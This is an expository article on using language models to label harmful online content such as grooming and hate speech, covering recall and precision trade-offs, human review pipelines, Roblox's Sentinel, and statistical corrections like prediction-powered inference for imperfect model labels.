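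To find out how common such misses are, people have to check items that the model confidently passed. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes such a check on discussions between software developers. A validator first picked out the labels most likely to be wrong, and people then checked 5,000 conversations that it had not picked. Of the 4,800 that the language model had labelled non-toxic, four were toxic, and of the 200 that it had labelled toxic, seven were not. The estimated error rate among all unreviewed conversations was 0.105%.

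Toxic conversations were so rare, however, that even at this low rate the model could have missed a sizeable share of them. The published figures imply that it labelled about 0.6% of the unreviewed conversations toxic, in which case it would have missed about one in eight of the toxic conversations in that group. Because this estimate rests on only four misses, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 26%.

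## Designing an annotation pipeline around known error rates

A project's purpose determines which of a model's errors matter most. Researchers looking for examples of abuse can tolerate misses but need high precision, because they would otherwise spend most of their time reading harmless chat. An investigator trying to find every child whom a suspect contacted needs high recall and has to accept more false alarms. Researchers measuring how common abuse is can use a fairly inaccurate model if they know its error rates on the same kind of text, because they can then correct the total.

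### Five roles for the model

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes five roles that a language model can play alongside human reviewers. The researchers, all at Google, tested four of these roles on 50,000 English comments that the company's reviewers had already labelled. Four sets of 10,000 comments broke the rules on hate speech, violent extremism, harassment and election misinformation respectively, and a fifth set of the same size broke no rule. Each test combined one harmful set with the harmless one, so prevalence was 50%.

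The models were two versions of PaLM 2. Both are long out of date, so the results are now useful mainly for comparing the roles. The table shows results for the larger version, prompted with five labelled examples chosen for their similarity to the comment. The researchers read the model's token probabilities and adjusted the threshold for each role.

| Role | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
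| Pre-filter | Recall above a set minimum, then few false alarms | Discarded 85–99% of harmless comments at 95% recall, and 55–98% at 99% recall |
| Urgent escalation, which acts on an item before anyone reads it | Precision above a set minimum, then high recall | Escalated 49–99.7% of harmful comments at 95% precision |
| Sole labeller | Precision and recall at least as good as trained people's | 90–98% accuracy |
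| Check on human labels | Finds enough real errors to justify the extra reading | Right in 34–49% of the disagreements that researchers reread |
| Aid to a human reader | Makes the reader faster or more accurate | Not tested on these comments |

Unlike the pre-filter results, the escalation results depend on prevalence. For hate speech, the model escalated 61% of harmful comments at 95% precision, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 3%. If 10% of the comments in a queue were harmful, the same error rates would give 69% precision. At 1% prevalence, precision would be 17%, and the model would escalate about five harmless comments for every harmful one.

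Sole labeller is the most demanding role for a model, because nobody corrects its mistakes unless a user appeals. Thomas and colleagues advise against using the same model to review those appeals. They also judged the other roles more suitable for the models of the time.

The model can also be used to check human labels. It disagreed with the reviewers on 5,896 of 80,000 ratings, and the researchers reread 100 of these disagreements for each policy. On hate speech, they sided with the model in 49 cases and with the reviewers in 43, and could not decide the other eight without more context. These figures are only a rough guide, because the researchers were not trained reviewers and saw each comment without the surrounding discussion. When harm is rare, most disagreements will be the model's false alarms. A team can limit the extra reading by rechecking only disagreements where the model is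 confident.

### Google's live queue

Thomas and colleagues then tried the model on a real queue of user reports covering more than 20 policies. About 90% of the reports were wrong, so human reviewers spent most of their time on harmless content. The researchers put all the policies in one prompt and broadened them to catch more violations. For example, a rule against dehumanising or stereotyping people by race might become a rule against discussing someone's race at all.

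The trial covered 2,700 items over 30 days. The model ran in shadow mode, meaning that Google compared its labels with the human labels but acted only on the human ones. At 95.1% recall, the model could have decided 41.5% of the items without human review.

If 10% of the items were violations, the model would have discarded about 1,120 items, including 13 of the 270 violations. People would have read about six items per violation instead of ten. The model would have flagged about 54% of the non-violating items, which is far too many if it labels alone but tolerable when people check every flag. Because the sample contains only about 270 violations, the true recall could plausibly be between 92% and 97%.

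In a separate trial, the model highlighted words that might break a policy, and reviewers made the decision. Their recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, but they were no faster. The trial compared two weeks with highlighting to the two weeks before, with more than 500 items in each period. The reviewers had volunteered for the feature, and a change in the mix of items could have affected the result, so highlighting a random half of the items would give stronger evidence. Thomas and colleagues also warn that this kind of help could bias reviewers towards agreeing with the model.

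### How much people have to read

If people check every flag and make no mistakes, the reading needed to find one harmful message depends only on precision:

readings per confirmed case = 1 ÷ precision

The table applies this to 100,000 messages at 1% prevalence. The Roblox rates come from the earlier test of gpt-oss-120b, and the YouTube rates from that of Claude 3 Opus. The Google rates, 95.5% recall and a 13.4% false-alarm rate, come from the hate-speech pre-filter on balanced data.

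| Method | Messages to read | Cases found | Readings per case | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Roblox rates | 26,500 | 714 | 37 | 286 |
| YouTube rates | 2,900 | 720 | 4 | 280 |
| Google pre-filter rates | 14,200 | 955 | 15 | 45 |

The YouTube rates would suit a project that needs examples, while the Google rates would suit one that needs nearly every case and can handle five times as much reading.

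The number of people available limits how much a team can read:

items read per day = reviewers × items per hour × hours per day ÷ readers per item

In their simulation of Twitter moderation, Tonneau and colleagues assumed that each reviewer reads 100 tweets an hour and that three people read every tweet. Under those assumptions, reviewers would need about 790 hours per 100,000 messages at the Roblox rates and about 87 at the YouTube rates. Three readings per item make errors less likely, but a team could save time by using a second and third reader only for difficult items.

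The simulation's purpose was to reduce how many people see hateful tweets, so it ranked tweets by a score that combined hatefulness with engagement, the number of likes, replies and shares:

priority = hatefulness score × log(1 + engagement)

With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. The formula would be a poor choice for prioritizing grooming messages, because it gives a tweet with no engagement a priority of zero however hateful it is, and a message to one child may never get any engagement.

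### Why checking flags cannot recover misses

People who read only the flagged items can remove false alarms, but they never see the misses. *Protecting Children from Online Exploitation* (Cook, Zilka and colleagues, 2023) found this when it combined software with an expert reader to study how offenders talk to children, using chats between offenders and adult decoys. Two of the researchers, both trained in forensic psychology, first labelled 6,771 offender messages for eleven strategies, such as flattery, making demands and stressing secrecy. This took more than 600 hours, or about 11 messages an hour.

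The researchers then tried a faster procedure on 67 conversations. Five automated methods, including a keyword search and a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, picked out the passages most likely to show each strategy, and an expert accepted or rejected each passage. Precision was about 94% compared with full manual labelling, which the researchers considered as good as manual work. Recall was only 52% when the expert saw the top passage for each strategy, and 63% with the top three.

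The expert could confirm a strategy only if the software selected a passage that showed it. Offering three passages helped because it gave the software more chances to include the right one, much as lowering a threshold would. Some strategies may have been missed because the expert sometimes rejected a passage that the original annotators would have accepted. The 94% precision wouldn't carry over to ordinary chat, since every conversation involved an offender.

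A random sample of unflagged items will contain some of the misses, but they are hard to find there:

unflagged items per miss = all unflagged items ÷ misses

With the unrounded Roblox rates (71.4% recall and a 26.0% false-alarm rate) and 1% prevalence, the classifier would leave 73,546 of 100,000 messages unflagged, including 286 harmful ones. That is one harmful message in every 257 unflagged messages, so finding 30 of them would mean reading about 7,700 unflagged messages.

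Even 30 misses give only a rough estimate of recall. The count could easily have been 20 or 43 by chance, so recall could be anywhere from about 64% to 79%. An audit of 1,000 messages would find only about four misses, widening that range to 49% to 90%.

An audit that finds no misses can also be misleading. If people read 1,000 unflagged messages and none are harmful, up to about 0.3% of all unflagged messages could still be harmful. At the YouTube rates, recall could then be as low as 71%.

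Auditors will also overlook some harmful messages. If they notice four in five of those they read and find 30 misses, the sample contained about 38 misses.

### Using two stages

A cheap first stage can discard most messages before a slower, more accurate model reads the rest. Thomas and colleagues suggest starting with one prompt that covers all policies, then sending possible violations to a larger model with a separate prompt for each policy. If a message must pass both stages to count as flagged, and the stages make independent errors, their rates multiply:

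combined recall = first recall × second recall

combined false-alarm rate = first false-alarm rate × second false-alarm rate

Suppose the first stage has 95% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate, and the second has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent, together they have 76% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding the first stage lowers recall by four percentage points but removes four-fifths of the second stage's false alarms.

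Two language models are unlikely to make independent errors. All seven models in the study of news comments over-flagged harmless text containing "you". Suppose that a tenth of harmless messages are banter that both models tend to misread. The first stage flags 92% of the banter and 12% of other harmless messages, and the second flags 41% and 1%. Their overall false-alarm rates are still 20% and 5%, but both now flag 3.9% of harmless messages. The table shows the effect on 100,000 messages at 1% prevalence, assuming for simplicity that misses remain independent.

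| Method | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage alone | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Two stages, independent errors | 760 | 990 | 43% |
| Two stages, shared false alarms | 760 | 3,840 | 17% |

When both models raise the same false alarms, the first stage barely improves precision, though it still saves money because the second model has fewer messages to read. Shared misses raise combined recall, which would be 80% instead of 76% if the second stage would have missed everything the first one missed.

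A team that needs high recall can instead flag a message when either model does. In this example, independent errors would give 99% recall and a 24% false-alarm rate. But if both models miss the same indirect grooming, the second adds little. The team can only learn the combined rates by running the whole pipeline on the same labelled messages.

Human reviewers can also miss harmful messages. If a model has 71% recall and reviewers correctly confirm 90% of the harmful messages it flags, the pipeline confirms only 64% of all harmful messages.

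### Roblox's Sentinel

Sentinel looks for patterns across a user's messages to find candidates for human investigation. It has run on Roblox since late 2024. It converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the message's meaning, rather than prompting a language model with a codebook. It then compares the embedding with two collections of messages. One contains about 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators found child endangerment, and the other contains chat from long-standing users with no safety violations.

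InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids* describes the score as a ratio:

message score = similarity to harmful examples ÷ similarity to normal examples

In Roblox's example, "Hey, how are you?" resembles normal chat, while "Where are you from?" resembles the start of a grooming conversation. Children often ask each other where they're from, so a single match isn't enough for a flag.

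An offender may hide a few risky messages among many friendly ones, which would keep the average score low. Sentinel therefore calculates the skewness of the user's recent scores, a measure of whether a few unusually high values stand out from the rest:

skewness = average of ((score − mean) ÷ standard deviation)³

Suppose a user sends 100 messages, of which five are risky and score 1 and the rest score 0. The user's scores have an average of 0.05 and a skewness of 4.1. Another user, whose scores are split evenly between 0 and 0.1, has the same average but a skewness of zero. Skewness also doesn't rise just because someone sends more messages, so talkative users aren't flagged for volume alone.

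Skewness can't be the only rule, though. One risky message in 100 gives a skewness of 9.8, higher than five risky messages would give, and if half of a user's messages are risky, the skewness is zero. Roblox says Sentinel also flags users whose messages strongly resemble the harmful examples, but its announcement doesn't give the exact rules.

InfoQ describes the design of Roblox's Sentinel as favouring recall over precision, which makes human investigation essential. Roblox's analysts, many of them former FBI or CIA agents, review the flagged cases, and their decisions supply new examples. According to Roblox, Sentinel was responsible for 35% of the cases the company detected in the first half of 2025. This figure isn't recall, because its denominator excludes the cases Roblox missed. The announcement gives no measured recall, precision or false-alarm rate.

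Because Sentinel learns from confirmed cases, it will probably find more grooming of the kind that moderators already know, and those cases will then become its new examples. Random checks of users it didn't flag could reveal other kinds. Roblox has released the code, and ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, now shares it with other platforms, which can test it on their own chat.

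### How the pipeline affects its readers

People tend to adopt a model's suggestions, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers label themes in excerpts from community conversations. In the main test, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 against the majority vote of workers who saw no suggestions. The same labels had an F1 of 0.79 against the majority vote of other workers who saw them before choosing their own.

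The workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster. The suggestions also changed the findings. One theme, basing decisions on data, appeared in 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them. The themes were subjective and the workers weren't specialists, so trained moderators might rely on suggestions less. They may still be swayed by them, since *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions.

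People should therefore label test data without seeing the model's answers. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study that labelled speakers' attributes in several languages, annators saw the model's label only after recording their own. This kept their first judgement independent but still helped them notice details they had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

A pre-filter also increases the share of disturbing material that reviewers see. In a random sample at 1% prevalence, one message in 100 is harmful, compared with one in four in a queue produced at the YouTube rates. A better model reduces the total reading but makes each hour of it more distressing, so a team shouldn't simply keep reviewers' hours the same when the queue becomes more concentrated. Cook and colleagues note that prolonged exposure to harmful content can cause post-traumatic stress disorder.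 In the Twitter audit, annotators were screened and briefed on the material, and they could withdraw.

*HateBuffer* (2025) proposes using software to soften hateful content before moderators see it. For grooming or coded abuse, the exact wording may determine the label, so reviewers would still need a way to see the original.

### Protecting children's messages

Chat messages can identify children even without usernames, because children mention their schools, addresses and accounts on other apps. Kaushik and Hasan ran their models locally, removed personal details and stored the raw data on a password-protected drive with no network connection. They published only short, edited quotations and did not release the dataset.

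None of the users had consented. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have been impractical and might have re-identified the users. A university ethics board approved the study after a full review. Because consent can't be the main protection in a study of this kind, it is more important to collect only the data the project needs and to limit who can read it.

Removing personal details can also remove evidence. If software deletes an account name, "add me on" may be all that remains of an attempt to move a child to another app. A placeholder such as "[account on another platform]" protects the name but keeps the meaning. The Roblox researchers used such placeholders and gave each username a consistent code, so readers could still follow who was speaking. The file they kept linking codes to usernames needed as much protection as the original chat.

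Before review begins, a project should decide what reviewers will do if they find a child who appears to be in danger. Researchers who hold only coded usernames may be unable to help unless someone can securely look up the account.

### A step-by-step procedure

1. Write the codebook and choose the model's role. Have at least two people label small batches separately, discuss their disagreements and revise the wording. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, found that repeated revision raised kappa between models and people by 0.1 to 0.5 on six tasks from management research. Use separate prompts for different harms if the codebook is long. When Thomas and colleagues put four policies in one prompt, accuracy on the last one, election misinformation, fell from 98.3% to 84.6%. Newer models may cope better, but this is easy to test.

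2. Label a random sample of the real text without model suggestions. Cheng and colleagues find that 100 to 200 documents are typically enough, but at 1% prevalence a sample of that size would contain only one or two harmful messages. Sampling risky-looking messages more heavily can reduce the labelling needed, provided that every message has a known chance of selection and counts in inverse proportion to it. A message with a one-in-five chance would count as five. Dobi and colleagues use this kind of sampling at Pinterest to measure rare violations without biasing the estimate.

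3. Use separate labelled messages for writing the prompt, setting the threshold and the final test, and don't split a conversation between them. Check the labels on the prompt's examples with particular care. In Google's test, reversing one of the five labels lowered accuracy on hate speech from 91.1% to 88.9%.

4. Set the threshold from the cost of each error or the number of items that reviewers can read. Then run the complete pipeline once on the final test set. Report recall, the false-alarm rate and the number of refusals for each type of harm and for any groups that the project will compare.

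5. Review the flagged items. If there are too many, read a random sample of them, because the highest-scoring flags would give an inflated estimate of precision. Hide the model's label and score, and mix in some unflagged messages. If the team accepts confident labels automatically, check a random sample of those too.

6. Audit a random sample of unflagged items, using the expected number of misses to decide how many to read. The unflagged messages mixed into the review queue can count towards this sample if the team chose them at random. Long runs of harmless text make it easy to stop paying attention, so add a few messages already known to be harmful and leave them out of the estimate. Tonneau and colleagues put four in every batch of 2,500 tweets and returned the whole batch to any annotator who failed to identify them.

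7. Test again after any change to the model, prompt, examples or threshold, and at regular intervals if another company hosts the model. Run the old and new versions on the same labelled messages and count the ones on which only one version is right. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

   test statistic = (newly right − newly wrong)² ÷ (newly right + newly wrong)

If a new prompt corrects 30 labels and spoils 18, McNemar's statistic is (30 − 18)² ÷ (30 + 18), or 3.0, which is below the usual cutoff of 3.84, so the improvement could be due to chance. The statistic should be calculated separately for harmful and harmless messages, because a large fall in false alarms can hide a loss of recall. Researchers can prepare for the developer retiring the main model by testing an open-weight backup beforehand. Cheng and colleagues found an open-weight alternative with no detectable difference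 in performance for every task on which a closed model had done best, although a small test can easily miss a real difference. If the model changes partway through an archive, labelling some of the same messages with both versions helps distinguish a change in the model from a change in the amount of abuse.

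## Using imperfect labels for statistics and for training classifiers

The share of messages that a model flags can differ from the share that is harmful, because it includes false alarms and leaves out harmful messages the model missed. Researchers who know the model's error rates can correct the overall share with a short formula. Comparisons between groups are harder to correct, because the model may make more errors on one group than on another. Developers also use model labels to train smaller classifiers, which can learn the model's errors too.

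### From the flagged share to prevalence

A model's flags consist of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

In the Roblox chat that Kaushik and colleagues collected, gpt-oss-120b labeled 12,023 of 36,857 conversations (32.6%) as something other than "Absolutely SAFE". In their test, counting any such label as a flag gave 71.4% recall and a 26.0% false-alarm rate. At that false-alarm rate, the model would flag 26% of conversations even if all were safe. If unsafe chat doubled from 14.5% to 29% of conversations, the flagged share would rise only from 32.6% to 39.2%.

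Moving the false-alarm rate to the left-hand side gives

flagged share − false-alarm rate = prevalence × (recall − false-alarm rate)

and dividing gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for screening tests:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the Roblox corpus, this is (0.326 − 0.260) ÷ (0.714 − 0.260), or about 14.5%, less than half of the flagged share.

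The correction assumes that the error rates measured on the test conversations also hold for the corpus. That is plausible here because those conversations were a random sample of the same chat, but it would be less plausible for other games or a later year. The correction also assumes that the reference labels are correct. If they aren't, the formula estimates how often the annotators would have called a conversation unsafe.

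The corrected prevalence estimate is uncertain because the error rates come from a small sample, and dividing by the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate magnifies that uncertainty. With 287 unsafe and 1,680 safe test conversations, the plausible range for the Roblox corpus is 10% to 19%. The human labels alone give a more precise estimate of 14.6%, with a plausible range of 13% to 16%. The correction is less precise because it uses the labelled sample only to measure error rates, not to estimate how common unsafe chat is.

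The Rogan–Gladen correction is most useful when the labelled messages are not a random sample of the corpus, for instance because they come from an earlier project. But that is also when the error rates measured on those messages are least likely to apply to the corpus.

Correcting a prevalence estimate for the classifier's error rates works badly for rare harms. At the YouTube error rates used earlier, a model would flag about 2.3% of a corpus in which 0.1% of messages were harmful. The false-alarm rate in that test could plausibly have been between 1.8% and 2.7%, so the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from 0.7% to −0.6%.

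### Comparing groups

Suppose 5% of messages are harmful in each of two equally large games, and a model finds 80% of the harmful messages in both. It wrongly flags 5% of the harmless messages in game A and 10% in game B, perhaps because players in game B address each other more. A researcher who knows only the overall false-alarm rate, 7.5%, applies it to both games.

| | Game A | Game B | Difference |
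|---|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Flagged share | 8.75% | 13.5% | 4.75 points |
| After the correction | 1.7% | 8.3% | 6.6 points |

The correction makes the false difference larger. It subtracts the same false-alarm rate from both games, which leaves the difference between them unchanged, and then divides by 0.725 (recall minus the false-alarm rate), which enlarges it. Dividing is right when both games have the same error rates, because those errors multiply the real difference by 0.725. When the error rates differ, dividing also enlarges any difference that the errors created.

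Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged news comments containing "you" too often, which made toxicity appear to rise with reply depth. When Yue and Vance applied the standard correction, this false rise grew from 0.93 to 2.02 percentage points per level.

They also simulated the correction for 471 combinations of a labelling system, a dataset and a statistic, using 2,000 randomly chosen human labels each time. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions. For 89% of the combinations, the corrected interval contained it in fewer than 90% of repetitions, and for at least half of them it almost never contained it. Calibrating the model's scores and averaging them over the corpus also failed. Adding more human labels only narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

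Rankings of communities can go wrong in the same way. Human labels could reliably order 74 pairs of news sites by their share of toxic comments, and Haiku's labels reversed the order in 16 of those pairs.

Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring error rates separately for each group. Fang and colleagues advise planning the human-labelled sample around the groups that a study will compare. Measuring each group separately takes many labels when harm is rare. The Roblox test contained about 36 unsafe conversations for each combination of game and age setting, which is enough to measure recall only to within about 15 percentage points.

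### Adding a random sample of human labels

Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, both from 2023, don't assume that error rates are the same everywhere. They use a random sample of human labels to measure how far the model's labels shift the statistic itself. For a mean, prediction-powered inference works as follows:

1. The model labels all 100,000 messages in a corpus and flags 12,000 of them, or 12%.
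2. People label 500 messages drawn at random and find 50 harmful. The model flagged 70 of the same 500 messages, including 45 of the harmful ones.
3. In the sample, the model's total is 20 messages too high, which is 4% of 500.
4. Subtracting this excess from the corpus figure gives 12% − 4% = 8%.

As a formula:

estimate = model's average over the corpus + average of (human label − model label) over the sample

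The human labels alone would give 10%. The combined estimate is lower because the sample happened to contain a higher share of flagged messages than the corpus (14% against 12%), and so probably a higher share of harmful ones too. The combined estimate also has a smaller margin of error, 2.1 points instead of 2.6.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the model is, because the average excess over all possible random samples equals the model's excess in the whole corpus. But a poor model can make the estimate less precise than one based on human labels alone. When harm is fairly rare, the method narrows the margin only if the model makes fewer errors, counting both false alarms and misses, than there are harmful messages. The example met this condition, with 30 errors and 50 harmful messages. The Roblox test had 519 errors and 287 unsafe conversations, so adding the model's labels would widen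 the margin from 1.6 points to 2.1.

A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the model's labels a weight:

estimate = human average in the sample + weight × (model's average over the corpus − model's average in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight for the Roblox data is about 0.26, which reduces the margin to 1.5 points. For estimating prevalence, labelling nearly 37,000 conversations with gpt-oss-120b therefore helped about as much as having people label another 260.

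Design-based supervised learning replaces the model's raw label with a better prediction. Researchers first choose items for human labelling, giving each item a known chance of selection. They then fit a small statistical model that predicts the human label from the language model's output and from other facts, such as which game a message came from. The prediction for each item comes from a version fitted without that item. Finally, they compute a corrected label for each item that people labelled:

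corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of selection

All other items keep their prediction. In the example, the chance of selection was 500 in 100,000, or 0.5%. If the prediction is the model's label, a false alarm in the sample receives a corrected label of 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.005, or −199, and a miss receives 200. These values are not meaningful for a single message, but the average of all the labels after correction is again 8%. Researchers can also use the corrected labels in a regression to compare games or follow a trend, without assuming that the model makes errors at the same rates in every game or period.

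### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often researchers would reach a different conclusion if they replaced human labels with a model's. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including hate speech, and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. One such hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and with labels from 18 models, using several prompts.

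The strongest models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about half. A conclusion was wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. This error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, and random guessing would produce a rate of roughly 60%. The rate ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some ways of classifying ideology and framing. Even when a model's labels correctly showed a difference, the estimate of its size was off by 41% to 77% on average.

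Part of this risk comes from treating results as either significant or not. Error rates approached 70% when the p-value was close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, where changing a few labels can reverse the result without changing the evidence much. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones. Newer models may do better than the GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation they tested, but a model's labelling accuracy explained only 8% of the variation in risk that the researchers could account for, and the choice of prompt explained less than 1%.

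A researcher who wanted a particular result could choose among the tested models and prompts to produce a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, and to hide 98.1% of the real differences. Researchers can prevent this by choosing and publishing the model and prompt before running the analysis, or by reporting every combination they tried.

Baumann and colleagues also compared 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false findings was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when human and model labels were mixed without correction. But a small sample rarely shows any significant difference, so it will also miss many real ones. With 1,000 human labels, conclusions were still wrong about 20% of the time.

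Design-based supervised learning and a similar method brought false findings down to the expected rate, but they raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Uncorrected tests treat thousands of model labels as exact, so they produce false findings far too often. A corrected test accounts for the uncertainty in a few hundred human labels, which may be too few to detect a small difference. The correction is still better when a false finding would do harm, but researchers should work out beforehand how many human labels their comparison needs.

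### Getting more from each human label

Corrections can be more precise when they use a model's probabilities instead of only its most likely category. *Beyond Hard Labels* asked three models for the probability of each category and compared the two approaches. One test used 300 human-labelled comments to estimate how the share of hate speech on Twitter and YouTube differed from that on Reddit. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, first with categories and then with probabilities. Human labels alone had a typical error of 5.23 points.

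| Model | No correction | Prediction-powered inference | Design-based supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.86 / 4.62 | 5.99 / 5.78 | 4.86 / 4.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.51 / 5.16 | 5.67 / 4.84 | 4.81 / 4.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.26 / 3.84 | 6.25 / 5.62 | 4.81 / 4.78 |

Using probabilities improved both corrections for every model, here and on two datasets about other subjects. The improvement was 3% to 21% for prediction-powered inference and 1% to 4% for design-based supervised learning. The simple form of prediction-powered inference, which has no weight, was usually worse than ignoring the model, as in the Roblox calculation.

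Qwen's uncorrected categories came closest of all. Its errors happened to be similar across the three platforms, but researchers couldn't have known that without human labels. Without correction, probabilities beat categories in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

The human labels used for correction contain errors too. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) handle these errors by applying the correction twice. Ordinary annotators label a random sample, and an expert reviews a random subset of that sample. The expert's decisions are used to correct the annotators' labels, and the corrected labels are then used to correct the model's.

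This method requires every item to have some chance of expert review. It would not work for the many projects that send an expert only the items on which annotators disagree, because the expert would never see a threat that both annotators overlooked. An expert might instead review nine in ten disagreements and one in ten agreements, and each agreement that the expert reversed would then count ten times. In simulations, some based on Wikipedia comments, the typical error was 10–17% lower than with the expert's labels alone, provided the annotators' labels carried useful information. The result describes what the expert would have decided, which may be open to dispute.

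Threadsafe, the method that Yue and Vance propose, saves labels by choosing more carefully which comments go to human raters. It uses about a tenth of the budget on a pilot sample and fits a model that predicts the raters' labels. It then collects the remaining labels in four waves, improving the predictions after each. Most of each wave goes to comments that matter for the statistic and are hard to predict:

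chance of selection ∝ weight in the statistic × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the predicted probability that raters will call the comment toxic. In a trend over reply depth, comments far from the average depth have the most weight. Among comments with equal weight, one with a *p* of 50% is five times as likely to go to raters as one with a *p* of 1%. At least a tenth of each wave is drawn at random, so comments the model is confidently wrong about still have a chance of selection. The final step divides each correction by the comment's chance of selection, as in design-based supervised learning.

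In simulations with 1,000 to 8,000 human labels, Threadsafe's confidence intervals were about three-quarters as wide as those from design-based supervised learning, which would need nearly 80% more labels to match that width. With only 250 labels, Threadsafe's intervals still contained the true value about 95% of the time, while those from PPI++ contained it in only 55% of simulations in the worst case.

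With 1,000 labels, the typical margin for the trend in the news comments was 0.54 points per reply level, narrow enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. With 8,000 labels, the margin was 0.16, still too wide to distinguish the raters' fall of 0.12 points from no trend.

### Training classifiers on model labels

A language model can label thousands of examples to train a small classifier that is much cheaper to run. Hakimi and colleagues compared this with human labelling in their study of hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They trained four small language models on human labels, on GPT-5.2 labels and on labels from the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B. They scored all the classifiers against majority labels from three to six people per comment. The scores in the table are averages over the four classifiers, and macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments.

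| Source of training labels | Comments | Labelling cost | Macro-F1 | F1 for hostile comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,800 | $316 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3,800 | Run locally | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 24,774 | Run locally | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels performed about as well as those trained on the same number of human labels, and the labels cost about a hundredth as much. Training on the larger set improved three of the four classifiers further but made the fourth worse than the version trained on human labels.

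The comparison somewhat disadvantages human labelling, because each human training label came from one crowd worker, and these workers agreed with each other only moderately. Majority labels would probably have trained better classifiers, but would have cost at least three times as much. An earlier run of GPT-5.2 also helped select the comments that people labelled, which could have favoured GPT-5.2's labels. However, Qwen was not used in the selection, and its larger set of labels did about as well as the human labels.

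Splitting the question in two had made the human annotators more consistent, and it also improved GPT-5.2's labels. The model flagged 30.2% of the comments when asked a single question and 21.8% when asked two. At 3,800 comments, the two-question labels raised macro-F1 by 0.02 to 0.05.

The classifiers trained on model labels were more confident when they were wrong. The share of errors made with over 90% confidence was 2–14% after training on human labels, 11–30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% with Qwen's. A moderation team that sends only uncertain items to people would therefore catch fewer of these classifiers' errors.

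Both models over-flagged comments about border control. People called about a third of 51 such comments hostile, while GPT-5.2 flagged 82% and Qwen 88%. Many of the comments attacked politicians or policy rather than immigrants, such as a question about who had caused the events of 2015. An expert's labels suggest that Qwen also over-flags comments across topics. The expert disagreed with Qwen on 29 of 120 comments, and in 26 of those only Qwen had called the comment hostile.

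The classifiers inherited the over-flagging. Comments about border control made up about 1% of the test set, but their share of false alarms was four to five times that for classifiers trained on model labels and 2.4 times that for classifiers trained on human labels. Removing these comments from the test set changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004, so the overall score barely reflected the problem.

The size of this effect is very uncertain because the test contained only about 11 comments on border control. The published figures imply that a classifier trained on model labels raised roughly five to nine false alarms on the topic, while one trained on human labels raised three or four. There is stronger evidence that the language models themselves over-flag the topic, and a classifier trained on their labels would probably do the same.

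A platform using such a classifier could wrongly remove a large share of the comments in one political debate while the classifier's overall accuracy looked fine. To prevent this, developers can compare human and model labels topic by topic before training, and have people relabel the training comments on any topic where the two differ widely. They also need enough test comments to measure the false-alarm rate for each sensitive topic.
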